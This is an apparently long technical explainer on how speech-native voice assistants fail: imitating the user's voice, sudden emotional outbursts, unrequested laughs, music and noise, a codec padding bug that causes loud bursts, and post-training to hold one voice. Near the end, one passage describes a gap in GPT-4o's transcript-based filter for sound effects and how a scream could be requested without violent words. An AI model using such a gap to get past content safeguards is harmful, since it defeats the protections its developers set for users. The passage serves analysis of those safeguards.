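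$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_v P(v \mid c)\, P(u \mid v, c)$$

Here $u$ is the next token, $c$ is the context and $v$ runs over the voices that might be speaking. $P(v \mid c)$ is the weight of a voice, meaning the probability that it speaks next given the context. $P(u \mid v, c)$ is the probability of the token if that voice does speak next. The formula describes a network's output and doesn't imply that the network contains a list of voices.

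Each new token then becomes part of the context and changes the weights. With only two voices in play, the rule for the change is short:

$$\frac{P(\text{user} \mid c, u)}{P(\text{preset} \mid c, u)} = \frac{P(\text{user} \mid c)}{P(\text{preset} \mid c)} \times \frac{P(u \mid \text{user}, c)}{P(u \mid \text{preset}, c)}$$

The odds of the user's voice are multiplied by how much better the new token fits the user than the preset.

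As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the user's voice starts with a weight of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. Consider whole frames instead of single tokens, and suppose a frame that sounds like the user's voice has a probability of 30 percent if the user is speaking and 1.5 percent if the preset voice is. Each such frame then multiplies the odds by 20.

| Frames so far that sound like the user | Odds of the user's voice | Weight of the user's voice |
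|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 20 to 999 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 400 to 999 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 8,000 to 999 | 0.89 |

After one stray frame in the user's voice, the model is still almost certain to continue in the preset voice, but after three it is more likely to continue in the user's. Three frames last about a quarter of a second at Mimi's rate of 80 milliseconds per frame. From then on, the model is continuing a voice it has just produced itself. AudioLM and VALL-E also continue the voice in a prompt, but their prompt is a recording, while here it is the model's own mistaken output.

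Real frames would vary widely in how much they shift the odds. Silence, or the hiss of an "s", sounds much the same from any speaker and would leave the odds nearly unchanged. A long vowel could shift them by far more than 20. Frames that sound like the preset voice push the odds back down, and these are much more common, so most stray frames have no lasting effect.

This feedback makes a slip into the user's voice quick and lasting. It doesn't make slips more frequent, at least in a model whose probabilities are consistent with each other. Averaged over all the frames that might come next, the weight of the user's voice stays at 0.001, so if one voice keeps the whole reply, that voice will be the user's in about one reply in a thousand. The feedback fits the abrupt change of voice in the "No!" clip better than it fits a slow drift over several sentences, which would need frames that hardly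 favour either voice, or a model that blends the two.

Real models differ from this simplified picture. Kyutai and others train largely on recordings with several speakers, where another voice may come in at any pause, so each pause in a reply is another point where the model could switch to the user's voice. Models also learn mostly from real audio, which seldom contains the odd frames a model can produce, so the prediction after an odd frame may be worse than the arithmetic assumes. A low temperature makes a voice with a weight of 0.001 even less likely to start, but it also makes the model less likely to leave the wrong voice once that voice has most of the weight.

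The starting weight therefore matters most. If something in the conversation raised it from 0.001 to 0.05, a single frame would bring the weight on the user's voice to 0.51, and a second would bring it to 0.95. The same consistent model would then end up speaking in the user's voice in one reply out of twenty.

### Losing track of the turn

A model could become more likely to use the user's voice if it mistakes who speaks next. A model that has only learned to continue conversations has not learned to speak for just one participant. Given the opening of a debate between two people, Xiaomi's pre-trained model generates both speakers, each with a consistent point of view. This works well for a debate, but on a call to an assistant, the same behaviour would produce the user's next line in the user's voice.

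Later training teaches the model to speak only as the assistant. This works less well when the end of the user's turn is unclear. Suppose a driver says "Find me a petrol station near the", a passing lorry drowns out the rest, and the software ends the turn. The assistant should ask where. But in most recordings of people talking, a sentence that breaks off there continues in the same voice, perhaps with "the next exit". If the model gives some weight to that continuation, it may finish the driver's sentence in the driver's voice.

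The words would therefore be a useful clue to the cause. If the model answered the question in the user's voice, it would have kept track of whose turn it was but used the wrong voice. If it said something the user might have said next, that would suggest turn confusion. The speeches about a promotion and an art program on OpenAI's developer forum had the kind of words that would suggest turn confusion, but the voice was unidentified. In the "No!" clip, the voice is the tester's, but OpenAI's caption does not make clear whose sentence the model was continuing.

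*MiMo-Audio* reports a related weakness in Xiaomi's instruction-trained assistant, "timbre discontinuities" in spoken dialogue, but doesn't mention whether the voice ever moves towards the user's. The assistant's training dialogues used synthetic voices drawn at random from a large library, so it had no single voice to learn. That seems enough to explain the discontinuities, even if the model never confuses its own turns with the user's.

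### OpenAI's footnote on short and inaudible messages

OpenAI's only published clue to the cause is a two-sentence footnote in the system card. OpenAI links some imitations to short, often inaudible messages, such as those sent when users are somewhere noisy or need to cough. It adds that real-time voice conversations require more turns than text chats, and that these turns are more often truncated or malformed.

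OpenAI does not explain how the two sentences connect. The second makes most sense if the company suspected that the malformed turns themselves contributed to the problem. A message containing only a cough gives the assistant nothing to answer, and in ordinary conversation the person who coughed usually goes on talking. Both facts would make the model more likely to continue in the user's voice.

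One difficulty with this reading is that a cough contains very little of a person's voice, and AudioLM and VALL-E needed three seconds of speech to imitate one. The model must have taken the voice from the user's earlier turns. If so, an inaudible message should rarely lead to imitation at the very start of a conversation, but could after several minutes of talk. OpenAI does not report where in the conversations its cases occurred.

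The footnote doesn't establish that short messages cause imitation. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases "some" refers to, or what share of all test messages were short or inaudible. If 30 percent were, about 30 percent of imitations would follow one by chance. The footnote also leaves the other cases unexplained, and the published example may be one of them. According to heise, Ars Technica suspected background noise, but that was an outside guess.

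Noise, short messages and broken-off turns also tend to occur together, so a correlation cannot separate their effects. OpenAI could separate them with an experiment, but the system card does not include one. It could take one recorded conversation and replace the user's last message with silence, traffic noise, a cough or half a sentence. It could then generate thousands of replies to each version and count how many were closer to the user's voice than to the preset.

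Noisy audio may also make a model drift from its preset voice without any confusion over turns, because the audio is unlike the training data. For example, before its final round of training, the speech model MimicLM got 4.3 percent of words wrong when the source recording was synthetic, as in its training examples, and 15.8 percent when it was real. After Feng and colleagues trained it further on real recordings, its error rate on them was still 13.8 percent. These are errors in words, so they show only that unfamiliar audio can make a model much less accurate, not that it changes the voice.

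Turn confusion and unfamiliar audio would both produce the correlation that OpenAI found, but they should lead to different imitations. If the model has confused the turns, it should say the sort of thing the user would say, in the user's voice. If noise has only made it less able to keep to its preset voice, it should give its own answer in the wrong voice, which could as easily be a stranger's as the user's. OpenAI describes only imitations of the user, which is slight evidence for turn confusion, but testers would notice their own voice much more readily than a stranger's.

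## Sudden changes of emotional tone

A speech-native model can suddenly change its emotional tone while keeping its preset voice. Suppose a user asks when the next bus leaves, and the assistant says "The next one is at" in an even tone, then angrily shouts "ten past four". The answer is correct, and a speaker similarity score might barely change because the voice is the same.

### What counts as an outburst

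An emotional outburst is an abrupt change of tone, taking a second or so, that neither the user's request nor the conversation explains. It is strong enough that a listener would call it rage, panic or sobbing without being prompted.

The first condition rules out slow changes. In *Advanced Voice Mode Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a ChatGPT voice that became steadily higher and faster during a conversation, on phones, Macs and Windows computers. The fault may not have been in the model, since software that plays a recording too fast also raises its pitch. A listener could still mistake the change for mounting panic.

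The third condition takes the most judgement, because much emotional speech is there by design. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company upgraded voice mode for paying users on 7 June 2025 to express certain emotions better, including empathy and sarcasm. A voice that softens when a user mentions a funeral is therefore working as intended. A user's request can also explain strong emotion several replies later, for example if they asked the assistant to stay angry for the whole conversation.

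Whether an assistant should mirror a user's emotion depends on the emotion. In *EMO-Reasoning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people how reasonable it is for an assistant to answer one emotion with another, and put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A sad reply to a sad user scored 0.9 and a happy reply to a happy user 1.0. An angry reply to an angry user scored only 0.4, hardly more than an angry reply to a neutral user (0.3), while a neutral reply to an angry user scored 0.8. Shouting back at a shouting user is therefore bad behavior, but it is not an outburst, because the conversation explains it.

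Current models seem to mirror users' emotions only in part. *SPEARBench* (2026), a test of how natural spoken answers sound, compared the emotion in questions and answers on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to in control). Human answers followed the question on all three, while the models' answers mostly followed its valence and showed little correlation with its arousal or dominance. The user's excitement is therefore usually a poor explanation for one of these models suddenly becoming very loud and excited.

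### The "No!" clip

The "No!" in OpenAI's clip is the only published example that a developer has described as an outburst. It is abrupt, and OpenAI's wording suggests it is strong. If the model was answering the tester, nothing in the caption explains the exclamation, but if it had confused the turns and was predicting the tester's next line, "No!" could be an ordinary thing to say.

The definition should depend on what an assistant has reason to say, since the user hears an assistant speaking. The clip probably meets that definition, though the caption omits what the tester had said before. It is still weak evidence for a separate emotional fault. Confusion about whose turn it is could produce both the exclamation and the user's voice, while a fault limited to emotion would not explain the change of voice.

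### Grok's scream

Some AI voices are strongly emotional by design. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released a voice mode for its model Grok 3 that swore and shouted, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* reported. Paying users could choose among several personalities that differed in delivery. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* noted that all of them used the same female voice.

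One of the personalities in Grok 3's voice mode was called "unhinged". The AI researcher Riley Goodside posted a recording in which he kept interrupting it to demand that it yell louder. By his account, it let out a 30-second scream, insulted him and hung up. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* compared the scream to a horror film.

The scream was not an emotional outburst in the sense used here, because Goodside was using a persona that xAI offered for this purpose, and he had asked for more yelling. At most, the scream went on longer than he had requested. If an ordinary assistant screamed the same way in reply to a question about buses, it would meet all three conditions. Software that looks for screams would therefore also need to check which persona is active and what the user has asked for.

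### How a model samples its tone of voice

Listeners recognise anger largely by pitch, loudness and pace. In a speech-native model, each frame of audio tokens encodes these along with the speech sound, so when the model samples the tokens for the next 80 milliseconds, it also determines the pitch and loudness of that moment. A developer can instruct the model to sound calm, but that only makes calm-sounding tokens more likely.

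A speech model learns its emotional range from its training audio, since millions of hours of recorded speech will include people who argue, weep and cheer. Later training restricts the model to a preset voice, but it doesn't necessarily restrict the emotions. Kyutai's actor recorded more than 70 speaking styles for Moshi, so the model has learned to express strong emotion in the assistant's own voice. An outburst therefore differs from imitation of the user, in which the model speaks in a voice that its later training never assigned to the assistant.

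An odd early sample can shape what follows, through the same feedback that can settle a reply into the wrong voice. In recordings, a person who shouts the first word of a sentence usually shouts the second, so a model that produces a loud first syllable is more likely to continue loudly. How long the agitation lasts depends on how readily the model returns to calm. Suppose, for illustration, that each agitated second has a probability of 0.8 of being followed by another. The agitation then lasts 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 seconds on average, long enough to alarm listeners. With a probability of 0.3, it lasts about 1.4 seconds, and many listeners would take it for a stumble.

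Emotional slips should usually fade sooner than slips into another voice, because the training data contains many examples of people calming down mid-sentence and far fewer of a speaker's voice changing into someone else's and back. This is an inference from how the models learn, and nobody seems to have tested it on outbursts.

Words and tone can also reinforce each other. A model that has sampled the word "No" is more likely to continue with an emphatic sound than one that has sampled "Certainly". *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) asked models to speak angrily or sadly throughout a conversation and scored the wording and the sound separately. When the emotion faded from the sound, it often faded from the wording too. Both could have faded because the model gave less weight to the instruction, so the result doesn't prove that one causes the other to fade.

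### A synthesiser with a fixed style

The developer of a cascaded system can give the synthesiser the same instruction, such as "calm and friendly", for every reply. Many modern synthesisers also sample audio tokens, so a sentence can still sound odd. But the synthesiser need not receive its own previous output, and without it, an odd sentence cannot directly affect the next one.

*Style Amnesia* offers a rough comparison. Lin and colleagues tested each system in 1,000 conversations, combining ten speaking styles, including four emotions, with 100 opening topics. A simulated user, built from a text model and a speech synthesiser, continued each conversation until the system had replied four times. An automatic judge checked whether each reply had the requested emotion. The researchers then measured how far the success rate fell, on average, between the first reply and the later ones. For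 example, a model that succeeded in 90 percent of first replies and then in 60, 50 and 40 percent would have an average drop of 40 points.

In a second run, they asked the models to restate the instruction before every reply after the first:

| System | Average loss of requested sadness, in points | Loss when the model restated the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 14.9 |
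| Gemini Live | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Cascaded system, told the style at every reply | 3.0 at most | Not tested |

The cascaded system had two advantages, a separate synthesiser and a reminder at every reply, and the last column suggests that the reminder mattered. The three OpenAI and Google models could still state the original instruction almost every time, but they no longer followed it as well.

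One reason may be that a model gives less weight to its instructions as a conversation gets longer. A network of this kind assigns a weight, called attention, to each earlier token when it predicts the next. Lin and colleagues measured attention in Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, using instructions to speak fast or slowly. The share of attention on the instruction fell from over 8 percent in the first reply to under 0.6 percent in the fourth. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a longer conversation divides the same total among more tokens. Even so, a developer's instruction to stay calm may have less effect as a conversation goes on.

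In these tests, however, the models lost emotion, and most drifted back to a happy or neutral tone, which Lin and colleagues identify as the models' default. This should shorten outbursts, and it may be why people complain about flat voices as well as wild ones.

### Anger in the voice and anger in the machine

Sounding angry is not evidence that a model feels anger. The model generates angry and calm speech by the same sampling process, using patterns learned from recordings of people, some of whom were angry and some acting. TechRadar's description of Grok becoming frustrated and finally snapping fits the sound well, but Goodside had selected the persona and asked it to yell.

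Lin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini sounded sad on request, without a reason to be sad, and then mostly stopped, although it could still report that it was supposed to sound sad. Whether any AI system has feelings is a separate question, and a steady, pleasant voice wouldn't be evidence that it lacks them either.

### What OpenAI's release notes admit

In its notes on the June 2025 upgrade, OpenAI warned that the new version could sometimes sound slightly worse, with "unexpected variations in tone and pitch" that were more noticeable with some preset voices than with others. It added that rare hallucinations persisted, producing sounds that resembled advertisements, gibberish or background music.

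Variations in tone and pitch may be much milder than an outburst, and OpenAI treated them as a matter of audio quality. They are still relevant because the same update gave the voice subtler intonation and more expression, and a model with a wider range of likely deliveries has more ways to produce the wrong one. OpenAI doesn't draw this connection, and an unrelated fault in the new model would fit the notes equally well.

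Free users received the upgrade from 17 July 2025. The short entry for that date repeats the improvements but omits the limitations. In August OpenAI added selectable personalities to ChatGPT, including a sarcastic "Cynic", but did not make them available in voice mode. Paying users could tell the voice how to speak, so an unexpected sneering tone in their conversations might come from an earlier instruction, but not from the Cynic setting.

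These notes describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* describes a newer voice model that says "mhmm" while the user talks. An October 2026 update, GPT-Live-1.1, made accents more natural. The entry for that update lists no known limitations, but this doesn't mean that tests found none.

### Measuring emotional stability

*EMO-Reasoning* comes closest to measuring outbursts directly. Liu and colleagues trained a network to estimate valence, arousal and dominance throughout a reply, and then added up the sudden jumps. If $\Delta E(t)$ is the change in one of these values $E$ from one step to the next, the penalty is

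$$\sum_{E} \sum_{t} |\Delta E(t)| \quad \text{counting only steps where } |\Delta E(t)| > 0.04$$

On a scale where 1 is the most stable, recorded human answers scored 0.967 for single replies to everyday dialogue. Among seven models, GLM-4-Voice scored highest at 0.902, and Moshi scored 0.665. dGSLM, an early speech model that works without a text language model, scored lowest at 0.564.

GLM-4-Voice's audio tokens, which keep the words and little else, may not explain its score. LLaMA-Omni is also built around a text language model, yet it scored 0.669, almost the same as Moshi. Moshi's low score may also reflect generally poor replies, since human raters gave them 0.293 out of 1 for relevance.

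The penalty is the same for a single jump of 0.6 in arousal as for ten changes of 0.06, so a shriek and a slightly unsteady voice can get the same score. Liu and colleagues also set the threshold low enough that about a fifth of the step-to-step changes in a collection of human podcast conversations would exceed it. Counting outbursts would require a much higher threshold and a check on whether the conversation explained the jump. The emotion estimates also agreed only moderately with human labels, with a concordance of roughly 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

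Liu and colleagues also tested Moshi and dGSLM over several turns, and both did worse than on single replies. They suggest that an early deviation in tone can spread through later replies. This fits how these models continue their own output, but the team didn't test the effect in isolation, for instance by inserting an angry reply into a conversation and measuring the next one.

*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 310 role-playing conversations averaging about 22 turns. An automatic classifier checked whether the emotion in the voice suited the role at that moment. The systems matched between 10.0 and 14.7 percent of the time. Picking one of the eight possible emotions at random would give at least 12.5 percent, so the systems did about as well as chance. The four cascaded systems did no better than the others.

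*RoleBreak* nevertheless provides little evidence about outbursts. To avoid rewarding flat voices, Wang and colleagues scored emotion only on the 1,856 turns that called for something other than a neutral or calm delivery. This was a reasonable choice, but it excluded the turns where unwanted anger would be clearest.

One model, PersonaPlex, also received the same user lines in neutral, angry, sad and happy voices. Its emotion score stayed between 9.5 and 10.0. The score measures only whether the reply had a suitable emotion, so it doesn't show whether an angry user makes the model angry. An angrier reply could have raised the score in some scenes and lowered it in others.

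Voice agents also need testing with difficult callers. OpenAI acknowledged that the synthetic questions in most of its GPT-4o tests might not capture users' varied intonation and emotion. For *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) had people rate agents that faced hostile or urgent users and bad audio. The listeners judged, among other things, whether the agent stayed stable and sounded natural. The study collected 48,053 ratings of spoken interaction, with three listeners per clip. The researchers work for Hume AI, which sells voice models, though the listeners didn't know which system they were hearing.

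These are good conditions for provoking an outburst, but a single outburst would barely change the average rating. If one clip in 500 contained a shriek and got a rating of 1 instead of 4, the average would fall by 0.006.

### The missing rate

No developer appears to have published how often its model has emotional outbursts. OpenAI's figures for its voice classifier cover only whether the model is using the correct preset voice, so an outburst in that voice would not count as an error.

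The existing studies are also too small to estimate how often outbursts occur. *Style Amnesia* includes 400 replies per model in which the model was told to stay neutral. Even if none of them contained an outburst, that would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that outbursts occur in fewer than about one reply in 133. To show that they occur in fewer than one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 replies without an outburst.

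At that scale a machine has to do the first round of listening, and machines are not very good at it. The emotion classifier that Lin and colleagues chose had a Cohen's kappa of 0.476 with human listeners, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose a better classifier caught every outburst and raised a false alarm on just 1 percent of ordinary replies. If one reply in 10,000 contained an outburst, a million replies would produce 100 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms. People would need about 28 hours to listen to the flagged replies at ten seconds each, which a large developer could easily manage.

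## Laughter, screams, music and noise nobody asked for

Speech-native models also produce wordless sounds. OpenAI lists background noises and sound effects among the things its text-based tests of GPT-4o could miss.

The causes differ by the kind of sound. Human sounds include laughs, breaths, moans and screams. Other recorded sounds include music, gunshots and background voices. Technical noise includes clicks, hiss and bursts of static, which come from the machinery rather than from anything the model learned about the world. These categories overlap a little. LAION's *Procedural voice captions with detected vocal bursts*, a demonstration of software that describes voice recordings, lists slaps as vocal bursts alongside laughs, gasps and sobs, although slaps are not vocal sounds.

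Users can also request such sounds, as Riley Goodside did when he demanded that Grok yell louder. A requested scream shows that the model can scream, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model screams unprompted. Reports do not always distinguish requested sounds from unprompted ones.

### Human sounds

People breathe, laugh and clear their throats when they talk, and a codec encodes those sounds along with the words. A model trained on recorded speech therefore learns to predict a laugh the same way it predicts a syllable.

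Meta AI (2022) wanted its speech models to pick up the nonverbal signals in conversation. According to The Decoder, Meta trained dGSLM, the early speech model that did worst in the emotional stability test, on about 2,000 hours of telephone conversations from a 2004 collection. The recordings had no labels, so the model could learn which sounds tend to come before and after a laugh, but not what a laugh was or when one would be welcome.

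A recording doesn't always contain the reason for a laugh. If someone on a phone call laughs because she sees her cat fall off a shelf, nothing in the recording explains the laugh. A model trained on many such calls should assign some probability to laughter without an audible cause. This is an inference from the training method, but it would explain why a model occasionally laughs while answering a question about bus times.

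Even a very small probability adds up, because the model samples again at every frame. If a laugh had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting at each 80-millisecond frame, about 1.2 percent of ten-second replies (125 frames) would contain one.

A cascaded system could also scream or laugh at the wrong moment if its synthesiser can make those sounds. One such synthesiser is Dia, a text-to-speech model whose screams and laughs are part of its appeal, according to TechRadar.

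### When a laugh is a feature

Block presents laughter as a strength of its speech model Dessa, which shows how hard it is to tell by ear whether a laugh is a fault or a feature.

Suppose a caller laughs as she tells a speech-native assistant that the airline has lost her suitcase for the third time this year. The assistant laughs with her, and she probably likes it. Then she adds that her father's ashes were in the suitcase, and the assistant laughs again. The second laugh is a serious fault, even though its tokens could be identical to those of the first, which a developer might well include in a demonstration.

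Sesame's *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, which introduces the company's Conversational Speech Model, notes that there are countless valid ways to say a sentence, but only some fit a given setting. It says a model needs the tone, rhythm and history of the conversation to choose among them. A program that checks for unwanted laughter needs the same information, because if it only detects laughs, it must either block appropriate laughs or let unwanted ones through.

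Murmurs raise the same difficulty. An "mhm" while the user is speaking shows that the assistant is listening, but a low groan at the same moment might make the user think something is wrong with the assistant. Listeners will disagree about sounds that fall between the two.

### The Alexa speaker that growled while counting

The clearest public report of unrequested human-like sounds is from June 2026, when the Alexa speaker described earlier frightened a family while counting to 40. According to Android Authority, the parent claimed to have reproduced the "guttural" sounds at least ten times. The video joins several clips, and breathing is audible between the numbers.

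The ten repetitions, if accurate, are the most informative detail. A random fault that occurred in one count out of a hundred would need about a thousand counts to appear ten times, and the family is unlikely to have asked for that many. Something about the request, the voice setting, the account or the speaker itself probably triggered the sounds. Android Authority's staff could not reproduce them on their own devices, which makes a cause specific to the family's set-up more likely. Another Reddit user described something similar, though in that case the assistant made the sound unprompted.

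The family had access to Alexa Plus, Amazon's newer assistant based on generative AI, so the outlet could not rule out one of its underlying models as the cause. One theory is that Alexa Plus's expressive voice styles were responsible, and another is that the counting was. A possible link between the two, though only a guess, is that people have to breathe when counting aloud to 40, so a voice designed to sound expressive might add breaths between the numbers, and a badly generated breath could sound like a growl. A damaged audio file or a faulty loudspeaker could also explain the repetitions.

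When the family asked about the noise, Alexa once attributed it to something in the "environment". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of the sound. The parent suggested "a genuine paranormal phenomenon", an explanation Android Authority did not endorse. The cause remains unconfirmed, and the outlet, which had asked Amazon for comment, reported no reply when it published the article.

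### Music, effects and other people's voices

Recorded speech often comes with other sounds. Podcasts open with music, radio programmes break for advertisements, and people talk in the background of home videos. Since a codec such as Mimi encodes all of this together with the speech, a model that can predict speech over music can also predict the music.

Unrequested music could therefore come from the training data. In many recordings, a jingle follows the end of a spoken passage, so a model that has just finished an answer may assign some probability to a jingle coming next. The advertisement-like sounds described in OpenAI's June 2025 release notes fit this explanation well, since advertisements are common between stretches of talk and would be odd for an assistant to invent.

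The sound may also come from the user's surroundings. If a user talks to the assistant in a café, the microphone also picks up clattering cups and perhaps a saxophone, which become part of the model's context. Xiaomi's pre-trained model continued recordings along with their applause and room sound, and AudioLM kept the acoustics of its three-second prompts. An assistant that continued the user's background in this way could produce café noise even after the user had gone home.

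A developer could tell these causes apart by comparing the unwanted sound with the user's recording. If the model produces jazz, for example, that suggests copying when jazz was playing in the user's background, and something learned in training when the room was silent. Background voices need the same comparison, plus a check of what they are saying, because a voice that answers the assistant's last question may mean that the model has confused the turns and is predicting the user's reply.

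OpenAI built filters to block music in GPT-4o's output, as part of its measures against reproducing copyrighted material. The filters suggest that OpenAI thought the model could produce music, but they don't show that it often did so unprompted.

### The claim about moans and gunshots

In August 2024, TechCrunch and other outlets reported that GPT-4o could be prompted to produce erotic moans, violent screams and gunshots. All three appear in the web version of the system card, in a footnote to the section on erotic and violent speech.

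That section explains that OpenAI restricts such speech by checking a transcript of the user's request. In the footnote, OpenAI adds that these measures "were not designed to include nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects" and gives a moan, a scream and gunshots as examples. It also reports "some evidence" that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects in general.

The footnote describes a gap in a safeguard. It does not report that any tester got the model to produce a moan or a gunshot, and its second sentence, if anything, suggests the opposite. The press claim seems to combine the footnote with the main text, where OpenAI acknowledges that users may prompt GPT-4o to produce erotic or violent *speech*. The PDF of the card and the version posted as a paper in October 2024 contain the same section without the footnote, so the section mentions no moans or gunshots in either version.

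Futurism claimed more broadly that GPT-4o could imitate "nonverbal vocalizations" such as sound effects and music. The music filters lend some support to the claim about music.

The stronger claim could still be true. GPT-4o's training data included audio and video, which very likely contained screams and gunfire. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-4o refuses requests for such sounds, and a model that refuses most requests will grant some. A user can also ask for a scream without using violent words, for instance by asking how someone sounds after stepping on a plug. But a requested scream would be a failure to refuse, which is a different fault from screaming unprompted. The card has no example of GPT-4o screaming unprompted.

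### Technical noise

Some noise arises after the model has generated its audio tokens. Qwen3-Omni's decoder, which turns the tokens into sound, produces 555 fewer audio samples than it should, a shortfall of 23 milliseconds. If software decodes a long answer in chunks and joins them, the shortfall recurs at every join. Chen cites a bug report that attributes audible clicks to it. The clicks can occur even when the tokens are perfect, so further training would not remove them.

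Other noise gets into the model through its training data, and Chen has traced one such fault from start to finish. It was discovered during the retraining described earlier, which gave Qwen3-Omni two new voices. Before such training, software must convert the recordings into audio tokens, called labels, which the model learns to predict.

A Mimi frame holds 1,920 measurements, and few recordings divide evenly into frames. A recording with 50,000 measurements fills 26 frames and leaves 80 for the 27th. Kyutai's software fills the rest of that frame with silence before encoding. The version in Hugging Face's widely used open-source library, Transformers, instead has each layer of the network fill its own gap with zeros.

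The difference matters because silence is zero only at the network's input. After the first few layers, silence is represented by other numbers, and a row of zeros corresponds to no real sound. On 512 test recordings, the two programs produced the same token 99.99 percent of the time in every frame except the last, where they agreed only 5.5 percent of the time. Six recordings matched throughout, and their lengths were exact multiples of 1,920.

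Chen then retrained the model on labels from each program, with and without silence added to the end of every recording beforehand, and changed nothing else. Each version spoke 40 new sentences in Chinese and 40 in English, several times over. An ending counted as loud if the final 80 milliseconds were above −20 decibels relative to the loudest 80 milliseconds of the sentence, which means at least a tenth of the amplitude:

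| Labels used for training | Loud endings, Chinese voice | Loud endings, English voice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, no silence added | 44 to 49% | 53 to 55% |
| Transformers, silence added | 0 to 0.3% | 0 to 0.3% |
| Kyutai's software, no silence added | 0% | 0.8% |
| Kyutai's software, silence added | 0% | 0.3% |
| Real recordings, for comparison | 0% | 2.5% |

With the faulty labels, about half the sentences ended in a short burst of noise. In the Chinese voice, the last frame was on average 22 decibels louder than the one before it, though a sentence normally fades to near silence at that point. Adding the silence, which engineers call padding, removed the bursts.

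The bursts were already in the training labels, and the retrained model learned them accurately. When Chen turned one set of faulty labels directly back into sound, 54 percent of the Chinese and 50 percent of the English recordings ended loudly, close to the rate in the retrained model's speech.

The exact percentages depend on the −20 decibel limit. The English speaker's real recordings end fairly loudly, and at a stricter limit of −30 decibels, 49 percent of the English endings would count as loud even after training on good labels. But the faulty labels produced more loud endings than the good ones in all 24 combinations of limit, time window and language that Chen tried.

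Ordinary tests would have missed the fault, because the retrained models made about as many word errors with the faulty labels as with the good ones, and their speaker similarity differed by no more than 0.001. Software that detects human sounds would not help much either, since LAION's detector by default ignores anything shorter than 100 milliseconds, and these bursts lasted 80.

### The same fault in a second model

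Sesame's CSM-1B, a smaller model from the Conversational Speech Model family, also uses Mimi's tokens, and the Transformers code for training it adds no silence. Chen first measured the probability the released model assigned to the last frame of each recording. The total log-probability was 119 nats (natural-log units) lower with the faulty labels than with Kyutai's, which makes the faulty frame less probable by a factor of more than 10⁵¹. Sesame's original training data therefore almost certainly did not contain the fault.

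After retraining on the faulty labels, CSM-1B ended 46 to 50 percent of its sentences loudly, but none when silence was added to the recordings. Because the effect also appeared in this second company's model, it is very unlikely to be peculiar to Qwen3-Omni.

Anyone who retrains these models themselves could run into the same fault. Chen found two public projects for retraining Qwen3-Omni's voice that use the Transformers encoder without padding, and reported the problem to the library's maintainers with a proposed fix. Padding also has to cover every recording. Software often processes recordings in groups and pads each one to the length of the longest, which leaves the longest with no padding. With groups of eight, 6 percent of sentences still ended in a burst, compared with 1 percent when each recording had its own padding.

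The experiment does not account for every burst at the end of a sentence. In a separate run with properly padded recordings, Chen retrained only the small module that predicts the last fifteen tokens of each frame and left the main speech network unchanged. Loud endings returned in 18 percent of the Chinese sentences and 10 percent of the English ones. The run covered just 40 sentences per voice, and Chen does not explain the result.

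## Training a model to keep one voice

A model keeps its preset voice only if it has learned to prefer that voice to every other voice in the conversation. Developers teach this mainly in post-training, the stage after pre-training where they train a general model to behave as their product should.

### Approved voices as ideal replies

Each post-training example for GPT-4o's audio pairs a conversation with an ideal completion, the reply the model should have given. OpenAI matched the voice of every ideal completion to the voice sample in the system message. If a man with a gravelly voice asks for the capital of Peru and the sample is a bright female voice, the ideal completion is "Lima" in the female voice. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the audio tokens of that reply more likely. OpenAI created the approved voices with voice actors.

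OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a range of user voices so that it would work equally well for everyone. To test this, OpenAI set the assistant's voice to the preset Shimmer and asked synthetic questions in 3 preset voices and 27 voices modelled on real English speakers from many countries. Accuracy was marginally lower with the 27 modelled voices, and refusals did not vary. OpenAI scored the content of the replies, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant's voice stayed the same across all 30 user voices.

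Varying the user's voice from example to example probably still helps keep the model's voice steady, because copying the sample always gives the right voice and copying the user almost never does.

Because every sample in the training data is an approved voice, the model could learn either to copy whatever voice is in the sample or to use the sample only to choose among a few familiar voices. Both rules fit the examples equally well. If the model then treated the user's speech as the sample, copying would produce an imitation of the user, while choosing would more likely produce another preset voice. The imitations heard in testing fit copying better, though they don't prove that the model learned to copy.

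Even after this training, OpenAI described unintentional voice generation as "a weakness of the model" and relied on an output classifier to end the conversation when it happened. The system card gives no rate of imitation before or after post-training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It does give before-and-after figures for a separate behaviour, refusing to identify people by their voices. An early version of GPT-4o refused in 83 percent of the cases where it should have, and the released version refused in 98 percent.

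### Why the ability survives

The mathematics of training explains why a mistake can become rare without disappearing. For each token, the training loss is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token in the ideal completion. The network first gives every option a score $z$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a wrong option $j$, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is simply the option's own probability:

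$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j$$

Each training step lowers the score in proportion to this slope, so it lowers the score of a likely mistake a lot and that of an unlikely one barely at all. In a simplified case with only two voices, where each step acts directly on the scores, $1/p_{\text{user}}$ grows by roughly the same amount at every step. If 1,000 steps bring the probability of the user's voice down to 1 in 1,000, reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 steps in total, and the probability never reaches zero. Real training rescales the slopes and changes weights that many predictions share, so the pace will differ.

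Post-training also shapes a model only through examples. If few of them contain, for example, someone coughing in a moving car, the model's behaviour in that situation depends on how well it generalises from the others.

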